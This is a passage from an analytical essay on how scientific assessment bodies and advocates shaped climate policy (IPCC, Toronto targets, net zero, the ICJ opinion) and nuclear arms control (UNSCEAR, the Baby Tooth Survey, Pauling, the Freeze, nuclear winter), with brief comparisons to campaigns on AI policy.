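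*The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) compared the conclusions of the 1985 Villach conference with earlier assessments and found that the predictions had barely changed since 1981, though the scientists' judgement about policy had. Many histories nonetheless treat Villach as the moment when scientists reached a consensus. Thomas Malone, who chaired a cautious American report in 1983 and advised Congress the next year to show "caution not panic", announced at Villach that he had reversed his position and wanted work on a treaty to begin. He cited the finding that gases other than carbon dioxide were bringing serious warming decades closer, although his own 1983 report had already included those gases.

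Franz attributes the change partly to who attended. Many participants were engineers and government scientists new to the subject, whose colleagues at home had to plan dams, farms and sea defences. Governments had also just agreed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, so a climate treaty looked possible.

The three sponsors then set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, a panel of six scientists with no budget and no duty to report to governments. One member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. His fellow organisers included Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund. The participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on estimates of how fast tree species can migrate, and calculated that carbon dioxide emissions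 might have to fall by up to 66%. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, objects that deciding how much warming society should tolerate is clearly a value judgement, which scientists had no special qualification to make.

The call for cuts reached the public at a conference in Toronto in June 1988. Its 341 delegates included 138 politicians, officials and advisers, 73 physical scientists and 50 environmental activists. In its final statement, the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) urged governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005. The delegates did not derive this target from the science. They estimated in the same statement that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would take cuts of more than 50%.

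Accounts differ on where the 20% figure came from. Some participants told Franz that activists had hijacked the conference. Others credited a working group on energy, which calculated that better efficiency could deliver a 10% cut and cleaner supply another 10%. Franz thinks the figure probably came from both. Campaigners used it as a benchmark for years afterward, although a conference dominated by officials and scientists had adopted it.

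### Did the advocates bring about the IPCC?

A popular explanation of the IPCC is that governments created it to take the subject back from outspoken scientists. The historian Weart (2013) gives this account in *Creating the IPCC*, writing that the Reagan administration feared more strong pronouncements from independent scientists like those at Toronto and preferred a panel that governments controlled. Oppenheimer also thought that the Bellagio and Toronto meetings had given impetus to the IPCC.

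The Toronto conference cannot have prompted the creation of the IPCC, because planning began earlier. In a 1998 history in *Climatic Change*, Agrawala found that American agencies were already discussing an intergovernmental assessment in 1986. The WMO's executive council asked for one in June 1987, or in May according to *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC. Both dates are months before the Bellagio workshop and about a year before Toronto. In March 1988 the WMO invited governments to join the panel, and the Toronto delegates later asked governments to support its work.

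Agrawala instead names three triggers: activism by Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP; American dissatisfaction with the advisory group; and disagreement within the US government. Tolba had just helped negotiate the ozone treaty and wanted another for the climate, so he wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz to urge action. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but the Department of Energy complained that the Villach report had not been prepared by government officials, and the White House thought the evidence inconclusive.

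An intergovernmental assessment would include officials, give the White House more time, and bring supporters of a treaty a step closer to one. Agrawala suspects that the Department of Energy had another motive, because its own climate assessment was competing with Villach for the same scientists.

Advocacy helped bring about the IPCC, although the decisive advocate was an official, not an assessor. The scientists' part is harder to judge. Peter Usher, who worked for Tolba, recalled that governments distrusted the advisory group because its membership was too narrow, and that they wanted their own scientists involved. Their complaint was more about who chose the experts than about what the experts recommended. Franz lists the 1987 workshops among the things that convinced some governments that they had lost control of the process. The workshops came too late to prompt the decision, but officials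 were still settling the panel's design until November 1988, so the scientists' demands could have strengthened the case for government control.

Scientists who had kept quiet about policy might have met the same distrust. Agrawala thinks the evidence on climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments signed the ozone treaty. He blames the lack of a climate treaty on politics, because any serious response would have meant restructuring energy industries and no group of influential governments was pushing for one. The Villach experts also came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and officials had not taken part.

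### What government control gave and cost

Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that many officials had learned about climate change and become readier to negotiate because the IPCC was intergovernmental. He regarded this as key to the convention. His testimony is the best evidence from these years that an assessment body can persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, but he was judging his own success, and the Toronto conference, the 1988 heatwave and the ozone treaty also encouraged them to.

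Government control didn't keep advocacy out of the IPCC. The United States chaired its first working group on how to respond to climate change, and reportedly used the position to argue that US policies were working and nothing further was urgent. *Origin and Design* suggests that the working group did some good by giving governments a place to bargain before formal treaty talks began in 1991, which kept the bargaining away from the scientific chapters. The lasting harm was to the IPCC's credibility. Agrawala notes that many people regard its summaries as politically negotiated, which has at times undermined them.

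### The 1.5°C limit

The Alliance of Small Island States, whose lowest-lying members could lose much of their land to the sea, started campaigning for a limit of 1.5°C well before the IPCC had studied that limit in detail. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, island delegates and activists used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Most large economies preferred 2°C. The countries that backed the summit's accord chose 2°C and agreed only to consider 1.5°C by 2015.

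Governments then held a review in which more than seventy experts answered negotiators' questions. The review's 2015 report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, though it described the science on 1.5°C as less robust. In Paris that December, the Marshall Islands helped assemble a coalition of rich and poor countries behind the 1.5°C limit. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments also invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would involve.

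Campaigners had won the 1.5°C limit as a goal before the IPCC told governments, in October 2018, what meeting it would take. In scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, when people remove as much from the air as they put in. The IPCC presented these figures as conditions for meeting a goal that governments had already chosen, so its report was policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

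Campaigners turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had twelve years to save itself. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's lead authors, wrote the following April that protesters should be wary of the slogan, because the scientists had never set a deadline after which action would be useless. Assessors can correct campaigners in this way without entering the argument about what to do, though Allen's correction got much less attention than the slogan.

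Protest was growing before the report. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Stockholm in August 2018. Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience, launched publicly at the end of October. In April 2019 it occupied sites across London, and police arrested more than 1,000 people. The IPCC gave these movements numbers and a date to cite, but its report can't be the reason they started.

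### Katowice

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, but some have later declined to endorse the reports. In December 2018, two months after approving the summary on 1.5°C, governments met in Katowice, Poland, and most wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. American officials had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. After an angry session with no agreement, the summit's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

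All four objectors produce large amounts of oil and gas, and nobody had found the IPCC campaigning. The dispute therefore suggests that neutrality is not enough to win acceptance. But the objectors managed only to weaken a verb in a diplomatic text, and the findings, which they had themselves approved, did not change.

### Britain's net zero law

Britain asked its independent advisory body, the Climate Change Committee, about a new emissions target on 15 October 2018, a week after the IPCC published its report. The committee recommended net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 on 2 May 2019, the day after the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The target became law on 27 June.

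The government had started moving towards a net zero law well before the protests by Extinction Rebellion and the school strikers, which look like the obvious cause. In March 2016 Andrea Leadsom, then an energy minister, told Parliament that the question was how to put the Paris goal of net zero into law, not whether to do it. In April 2018, before Extinction Rebellion had held a protest, her successor, Claire Perry, announced that she would seek the committee's advice once the IPCC had reported. Extinction Rebellion also demanded net zero by 2025, a date the committee never came close to recommending.

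Theresa May's circumstances may explain the timing better. She had announced her resignation as prime minister in May 2019 and wanted an achievement to leave behind. Cost also mattered. The committee estimated that net zero would cost 1% to 2% of national income in 2050, the same range that Parliament had accepted in 2008 for an 80% cut. The range had stayed the same because wind power and batteries had become much cheaper. The protests probably made it harder for anybody to object, and MPs approved the target without a vote after a short debate. Without the protests, Britain might still have adopted the target, perhaps later and with more argument.

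Campaigners had a clearer effect a decade earlier. Friends of the Earth ran a long campaign for the Climate Change Act of 2008, which created the committee as a permanent source of evidence and requires ministers to explain themselves to Parliament if they reject its advice on targets.

The law requires the committee to recommend targets, so it is not an assessment body like the IPCC. It isn't a campaigner either, since it doesn't organise marches or lobby voters. Ministers could accept its recommendation partly because they had asked for it. This poses a problem for the strict argument for separation, in which any recommendation endangers an assessor's standing. An assessor with a mandate to recommend may lose less standing than a scientist who makes an uninvited demand.

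That authority depends on continued political support. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the 2008 Act, which her party had supported almost unanimously. The committee's role had not changed, but cross-party agreement had broken down.

### The students and the court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu started a campaign to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. They persuaded Vanuatu's government, which spent years recruiting other governments. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution, sponsored by 132 countries, that asked the court what international law obliges states to do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail.

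The judges met IPCC authors before the hearings. In their unanimous opinion of July 2025, they relied mainly on IPCC reports for the science, noting that the participants agreed these were the best available. They treated 1.5°C as the primary goal under the Paris Agreement. They also found that a state may be breaking international law if it fails to take appropriate action to protect the climate, for instance by granting fossil fuel licences, and that it may owe compensation to the countries it harms.

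The division of labour was clearer here than in any of the other cases. The students could rely on the IPCC for evidence that the world was warming, and the IPCC did not have to say what anyone owed Vanuatu. Large emitters, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, argued that the climate treaties already contain all the relevant duties. They did not seriously contest the science, and doing so would have been hard because they had approved the IPCC's findings sentence by sentence.

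The opinion is advisory, and no court can force a large emitter to follow it. It is mainly useful in other courts, where lawyers can cite it against governments and companies. An AI campaign could not copy this route directly, because no government has approved the UN panel's findings and no treaty sets a limit on AI comparable to 1.5°C.

### James Hansen

The American climatologist James Hansen both assessed the evidence and acted as an advocate. On 23 June 1988, as head of a NASA research institute, he told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not natural variation. Many colleagues thought this went beyond the evidence. The Toronto conference opened four days later, and Franz lists Hansen's testimony and the heatwave among the reasons so many reporters attended.

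He became a campaigner about two decades later. Police arrested him at protests against coal mining and Keystone XL, a planned pipeline to carry Canadian oil to the United States. He left NASA in 2013 to campaign and support lawsuits more freely. He wanted a rising fee on carbon, with the money returned to the public in equal shares.

The United States never adopted Hansen's carbon fee. President Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, but thousands of people had protested against it for years and nobody can isolate Hansen's contribution. By most measures he had more influence in 1988, when he presented evidence, than in the years when he demanded policies. The comparison is weak, because the record heat that summer also helped him.

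His campaigning doesn't seem to have ended his scientific career. He has continued to publish, and colleagues who dispute his recent claims that warming is accelerating mostly argue about the physics. He also didn't visibly damage the IPCC, whose reports never depended on his word. A famous scientist's campaigning is a smaller problem when the field also has a large, separate assessment body.

Hansen also thought that caution has drawbacks, and argued in 2007 that scientific reticence was leading his colleagues to understate how far the sea might rise. An assessor who thinks a panel's procedure causes this kind of understatement has a reason to speak outside the panel.

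### A call to stop assessing

Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White drew a more drastic conclusion in *The Tragedy of Climate Change Science*, published at the end of 2021. They argued that governments had broken an unwritten contract between science and society, under which the public pays for research and governments act on it. They thought that more reports would only record this failure in greater detail and that more advocacy by scientists was unlikely to work. The three, including Glavovic, who was an IPCC author, proposed that scientists observe a moratorium on IPCC assessments until governments met their responsibilities.

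Withholding assessments would make them a means of pressure, just as strikers withhold their labour. A strike works if the employer wants the work. Governments already trying to act would miss the IPCC most, along with poor countries that need its findings to plan for floods and drought. The governments that objected at Katowice would face one less source of embarrassment. Other climate scientists also pointed out that decisions about adaptation need regional detail that research has not yet produced.

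The proposal does identify a weakness in the division of labour. Assessors who only describe the problem have nothing to withhold or bargain with, and if campaigners fail, the assessors can go on describing it indefinitely.

### Governments that leave, and governments that delay

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, which has a rule against promoting any climate policy. According to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the administration complained that many of the organisations "promote radical climate policies".

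Withdrawing from the IPCC is more a practical matter than a legal one. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that, for UN bodies, withdrawal means ceasing to participate or pay. According to ABC Color's *Grupo sobre el cambio climático se da por informado de decisión* (2026), the IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the WMO, with or without a formal announcement, so the United States could return at any time. The US administration had in effect already left in February 2025, when, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*, it halted its scientists' participation and did not attend a planning meeting in Hangzhou.

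Some American researchers have stayed involved in the IPCC. Universities with observer status can nominate experts directly, and several have formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to keep American researchers participating.

The United States' decision to leave the IPCC is poor evidence about the IPCC's conduct, because the administration left 65 other bodies on the same day and opposes climate policy in general. It would presumably have left a more outspoken IPCC too. Careful neutrality may have limited the damage, since no other major government followed immediately.

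The governments that stayed in the IPCC have caused a different problem. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree when the panel should publish its next set of reports. Many countries want all three main reports in time for 2028, when governments will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a decision. The governments had not agreed a budget either, which left the panel in what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis". In November, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported on an open letter in which authors working on the coming reports warned about the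 money and the timetable.

These governments can hold up the assessment because governments control it. That control made officials willing to negotiate in 1990, but it also lets a few governments keep the newest evidence out of the 2028 review. The effect is close to the moratorium that Glavovic and his colleagues wanted, except that it favors delaying climate action. Governments don't have this control over the reports of the UN's AI panel, though they do decide whether to renew the panel.

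### Emissions kept rising

The Toronto delegates wanted emissions to fall by a fifth by 2005. Burning fossil fuels released about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1988, so their goal implied about 17.6 billion. Emissions in 2005 were actually about 30 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that tracks emissions, put the 2025 total at about 38 billion tonnes, a record. Inside Climate News reported in October 2026 that a UN report had found the 1.5°C limit no longer feasible.

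Figures like these support the journalist who told the UN's AI panel that the IPCC's approach "didn't work", but others show some progress. British emissions have fallen by about half since 1990. UNEP estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3°C to 3.5°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Nobody can observe a world without the IPCC or without the protests, so these figures can't show how much either contributed, or whether scientists who did both assessment and advocacy would have achieved more.

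Ozone policy is a partial comparison. The early ozone assessments were small, informal and driven by scientists. Tolba pushed hard for a treaty, and governments agreed to binding cuts in 1987, before the IPCC existed. Usher told Agrawala that assessors could not repeat this for the climate, because "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics". Ozone-destroying chemicals came from a few industries that could develop substitutes, whereas whole economies depended on fossil fuels.

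The simple model of evidence and pressure leaves out affordability. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a government must also find the policy affordable. If the chance that it accepts the evidence is 0.6 and the chance of sufficient pressure is 0.3, the chance of action is 0.162 when the chance of affordability is 0.9, and 0.018 when it is 0.1. If merging assessors with campaigners cut the chance of acceptance to 0.5 and added no pressure, the chances of action would fall to 0.135 and 0.015. Separation therefore raises the chance of action by a fifth in both cases, which is 2.7 percentage points when the policy is likely to be affordable and 0.3 when it is not.

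A pause in AI development would require companies and governments to give up something they value highly, so in this respect it is more like phasing out fossil fuels than phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. Climate policy has become more affordable, mainly because engineers, manufacturers and subsidies made clean energy cheaper. In 2019, Britain's Climate Change Committee could recommend net zero at a cost Parliament had already accepted, but it could not have done so with the technology of 1988.

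## Evidence and pressure in nuclear arms control

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They were willing to do so because they could go on testing underground. Later campaigners asked for much more, first a freeze on nuclear arsenals and then a ban on the weapons themselves, and the nuclear powers accepted neither. In all three disputes, scientists and doctors had to decide whether to describe the effects of nuclear explosions or to campaign against them, and some of the best known did both.

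### The argument over fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, was almost three times as powerful as its designers had expected. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), radioactive debris from the explosion, known as fallout, poisoned fish and Marshall Islanders. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth, where it can cause cancer.

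In December 1955 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to evaluate the evidence. Some historians think governments hoped the committee would delay a test ban, much as some American officials later hoped the IPCC would delay a climate treaty. The table compares UNSCEAR with three other participants in the debate.

| | What they did | What they asked for | How American officials responded |
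|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | Reviewed the evidence on radiation | Nothing; it left the decision to governments | Feared its report would add to pressure for a halt |
| St Louis Committee for Nuclear Information | Explained fallout to the public and measured strontium-90 in baby teeth | Officially nothing | Helped to pay for the tooth survey |
| SANE, a campaign group | Ran advertisements, petitions and rallies | An end to testing | A Senate subcommittee alleged Communist involvement |
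| Linus Pauling, a chemist | Estimated the harm and organised a petition | An international agreement to stop tests | The same subcommittee summoned him to testify |

### A committee that left the decision to governments

Fifteen governments, including both superpowers, sent scientists to UNSCEAR. While the committee was writing its first report, the Soviet Union proposed that it call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had just suspended its own tests, so such a call would have endorsed its diplomacy. The committee rejected the proposal by ten votes to three, with two abstentions, according to an August 1958 press report, *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* (Papers Past). An Indian proposal to name tests as the main current source of rising contamination also failed, with five votes in favor, including that of the United States, five against and five abstentions.

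The committee instead wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, and that decisions about doing so lay outside its scope. It also admitted that its estimates might be too high or too low.

American diplomats thought this restraint would make little difference. Three months before publication, Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, warned Washington in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN* that people would read the sentence about health as a call to stop testing. He noted that tests caused only a fraction of the harm from medical and natural radiation, but doubted that the public would care. Although many of the facts had already appeared in an American scientific report, he expected them to carry more weight coming from the UN. He advised the government to announce a suspension before the report came out if it was already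 moving towards one.

This telegram is unusually good evidence of how a neutral assessment affects governments, because Lodge was writing in secret and had no reason to flatter the committee. He expected that a report without recommendations would increase the pressure on his government. The UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) claims that UNSCEAR's reports laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty, but this is weaker evidence because the UN is describing its own success.

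On 22 August 1958, twelve days after the UNSCEAR report appeared, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. He had a more immediate reason than the report. Scientists from both blocs had spent the summer in Geneva studying whether monitoring stations could detect secret tests, and had just agreed that they could detect most of them. The scientists weren't asked whether a ban was a good idea, and neither they nor UNSCEAR, which had described the harm, recommended a policy.

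### The baby teeth of St Louis

In May 1957 Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St Louis, helped Pauling and the physicist Edward Condon draft a petition against nuclear tests. A month later he wrote to Pauling about a plan for a local committee that would give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves". He kept this public information work and his advocacy in separate organisations.

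The committee began in the spring of 1958 with 185 members, about half of them women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Several of the founding groups already belonged to the movement against the bomb, and the scientists had to persuade the other members to limit the committee to providing information. Moore (2007), in *Disrupting Science*, gives both practical and principled reasons for the scientists' choice. Opposing government policy was risky because security investigators were targeting scientists. Earlier attempts to get colleagues to take a common position had failed, and scientists disagreed about how harmful fallout was. The founders also thought democracy needed citizens who could judge for themselves.

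Its main project was the Baby Tooth Survey. A child's front teeth absorb strontium-90 around the time of birth and keep much of it. Children lose those teeth at about seven, so a tooth that fell out in 1958 showed exposure in about 1951. Volunteers collected some 300,000 teeth. The first results, in 1961, showed far less strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1951 than in those of children born in 1954. By 1963 the committee was reporting a thirtyfold rise since 1951. The US Public Health Service gave the survey grants, although it was measuring fallout from the government's own tests. The agency would have been less likely to fund a group that demanded a test ban.

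The committee did not always appear neutral. *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey*, from the archive of committee member Friedlander, lists an August 1962 headline from a St Louis newspaper, "CNI urges abandonment of nuclear race". The newspaper may have exaggerated, but its readers would have seen the committee as a campaigner.

Admirers have also exaggerated the survey's influence. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that grassroots activism and the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's temporary halt to tests. The activism may have contributed, but Eisenhower announced his offer to halt tests four months before the survey began. The Appendix credits the survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty. The most direct evidence for this is a recollection by the son of Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, that Kennedy telephoned her about it.

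The survey is better evidence that the treaty worked. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years of the ban, according to History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, so decay alone would have removed only about 9% in four years (1 − 2^(−4/29)). Most of the fall must have come from the end of large atmospheric tests.

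### What advocacy cost Pauling

Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, presented the petition to the UN in January 1958 with the signatures of 9,235 scientists. He estimated that the tests up to that year would eventually cause about a million seriously defective births and two million deaths before or soon after birth. Time complained that he presented the genetic harm without qualification when the question was still open. UNSCEAR's draft report gave a range of 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year if tests continued, under its most unfavourable assumptions. The two estimates measure different things, but the committee's range shows how uncertain any single figure was.

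Pauling was closer to the truth than his critics about whether small doses of radiation are harmful. Officials assumed that radiation below some threshold was safe, whereas scientists now generally assume that even small doses carry some risk. Pauling's critics could be overconfident too. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the development of the hydrogen bomb, suggested in *Life* magazine that fallout might even be helpful.

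Pauling's opponents in the Senate were less interested in his claims about genetic damage than in who had helped with his petition. In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures, and he refused because he expected the senators to use the names for reprisals. The CIA's *The Case of Dr. Pauling* records that Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the hearing, said the only issue was whether Communists had played a substantial part in the petition. About two in five of the signatures came from socialist countries, which made it easier for the senators to raise that issue. More careful caveats about genetic damage would not have protected Pauling.

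The attacks also reached SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. In 1958 Time's *How Sane the SANE?* described Pauling as the group's "scientific anchor man" and emphasized his support for Communist causes. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1961 that when senators accused SANE of Communist links, its leaders closed its New York branches, set up new ones and barred Communists from membership. This seems to have protected SANE's respectability, but the group lost some of its most active members as a result.

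This history only partly supports separating assessment from advocacy. Campaigning made Pauling and SANE easy to attack, while the St Louis committee kept collecting teeth with federal money. But Pauling's advocacy doesn't seem to have discredited the evidence on fallout, which by then came from several independent sources. The Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize for the campaign on the day the treaty came into force.

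### How much the missile crisis explains

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, is the main rival explanation for the test ban treaty. As the crisis ended, Kennedy named a test ban as a priority in his letters to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev also had a growing quarrel with China, which was building its own bomb and opposed any deal with Washington.

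But the American government had offered almost the same treaty before the crisis. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the United States and Britain put forward a draft in August 1962 that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. The crisis therefore helps explain why Khrushchev changed his mind, and public alarm about fallout helps explain why the Americans had made the offer. SANE could put pressure on Kennedy but hardly any on Khrushchev. Its chairman, Norman Cousins, carried messages between the two leaders in the winter and spring after the crisis, but as an intermediary rather than a campaigner.

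When Kennedy announced the agreement in July 1963, he gave four reasons for it, in this order: lower tension, less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers and a slower arms race. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* quotes him on "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". He conceded in the same speech that their number might seem small beside natural hazards, but said that this was not a statistical issue. Lodge had made the same comparison with natural hazards in 1958. A politician had to judge whether the number scientists could estimate was acceptable.

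The terms of the treaty fit both explanations. It banned the tests that spread fallout, which were also the tests each side could detect without inspectors in the other's territory. Inspections had been the main obstacle to a complete ban. American military leaders accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and the United States carried out most of its tests after 1963.

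SANE's supporters count the treaty as its greatest achievement. But in *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how the American antinuclear movement faded after 1963, although the arsenals kept growing. The campaign had mobilised people against fallout in milk, and once the treaty reduced that danger, many of them saw no urgent reason to oppose the weapons.

### The Freeze and Ronald Reagan

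Activism returned in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted a call for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the Nuclear Freeze campaign. In June 1982 the campaign helped draw about a million people to a demonstration in New York, one of the largest political demonstrations in American history, according to Nautilus Institute's *Freeze* (2012). Voters backed a freeze in most of the states that held referendums on it in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution for one in 1983.

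Forsberg was both an analyst and a campaigner, but her opponents seldom objected to this. They argued that a freeze would stop the United States from deploying weapons it needed, and that nobody could verify one without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. A White House file in the Reagan Library contains both arguments, along with plans for a citizens' committee to promote strong defence. Neutral experts could have studied the technical question of verification, as the Geneva experts had for the test ban, but the two governments never asked an official joint group to study it for a freeze.

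President Reagan never accepted a freeze, and American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983 despite huge protests there. But he began talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigners deserve. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the world's antinuclear movements, thinks they pushed Reagan into negotiating. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House had seen the Freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Paul Lettow emphasises that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, dates Reagan's change of approach to late 1983 and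 early 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and attributes it largely to his alarm about how close war might be.

These accounts are partly compatible. The Freeze probably made Reagan more careful when talking about nuclear war and more willing to open talks. It can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted deep cuts after 1985. Gorbachev is a much better explanation for that. Without domestic pressure, though, Reagan might have made fewer proposals for Gorbachev to accept.

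### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

Sagan was the best-known astronomer in the United States, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. In 1983 he and four colleagues calculated how much the ground would cool if burning cities sent huge amounts of smoke into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight. They called this cooling nuclear winter. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15°C and −25°C, and that about 100 megatons exploded over cities might be enough for a severe effect.

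*Science* published their paper on 23 December 1983. Sagan had described the results nearly eight weeks earlier in *Parade*, a magazine that came free with Sunday newspapers, and at a public conference in Washington. He also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The superpowers together had about 18,000, so this meant cutting about 90% to 97% of them.

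Critics complained that Sagan had gone to the public before the paper appeared, although about a hundred scientists had examined the results at a private meeting that April. The more serious problem was that his policy depended on the least certain part of the science. The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans, winds or seasons. The oceans would warm the land and the smoke would be patchy, and nobody knew how much of it rain would wash out. A threshold calculated from such a model, and therefore the number of warheads Sagan thought safe, could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

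Later models reduced the estimates. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model, wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions were now very unlikely, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". By 1990 Sagan and his colleagues were reporting average midsummer cooling of 10°C to 20°C across the northern mid-latitudes, compared with the fall of around 30°C or more implied by their 1983 figures.

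The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international federation of scientific organisations, studied the same question outside any campaign. It gathered about 300 scientists from more than thirty countries, and its report, published in 1985 and 1986, concentrated on farming. The report found that crops are so sensitive to cold, and countries so dependent on trade in food and fertiliser, that more people might starve after a large nuclear war than die in the explosions. This conclusion didn't depend on Sagan's deep freeze or his threshold, so it survived the dispute over temperatures better than his did.

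Sagan's advocacy made the finding easier to dismiss as politics, and conservative critics did so. But the estimates fell because the models improved, and they would have fallen even if he had stayed silent. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in 1984 and considered severe cooling a clear possibility, so the idea was still respectable after a year of his publicity. The Pentagon accepted the possibility too, in a 1985 report to Congress, but rejected what Sagan wanted and concluded that the risk strengthened the case for existing policies, including missile defence.

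His personal credibility probably suffered more in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so. He later admitted the mistake, a forecasting error that would also have embarrassed a neutral expert.

The evidence that warnings of nuclear winter influenced governments comes mostly from the Soviet side. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was speaking long afterwards, and he also had strong economic reasons to cut military spending. If he was right, Sagan's publicity may have done some good in Moscow, though it achieved little in Washington.

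Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Since 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues, using modern climate models, have found severe cooling that lasts for years. A group at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot to high altitudes than Robock's group had assumed. The disagreement is mainly about how cities burn and how much soot rises above the rain clouds.

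### A ban without the nuclear powers

After the Cold War, campaigners turned to the human consequences of nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had helped survivors in Hiroshima in 1945, and in 2010 it warned governments that nobody could give adequate aid after a nuclear attack. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 where doctors, scientists and survivors presented evidence. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, pressed governments to turn that evidence into a treaty.

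The division of labour was not strict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is neutral between the sides in a war, but not about nuclear weapons, since in 2011 the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement called for a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate them. It was an advocate with an unusual reputation, earned by treating the wounded on every side. Governments that reject the treaty banning nuclear weapons still work with the ICRC in war zones, so a long record of neutrality in one activity can evidently withstand open advocacy in another.

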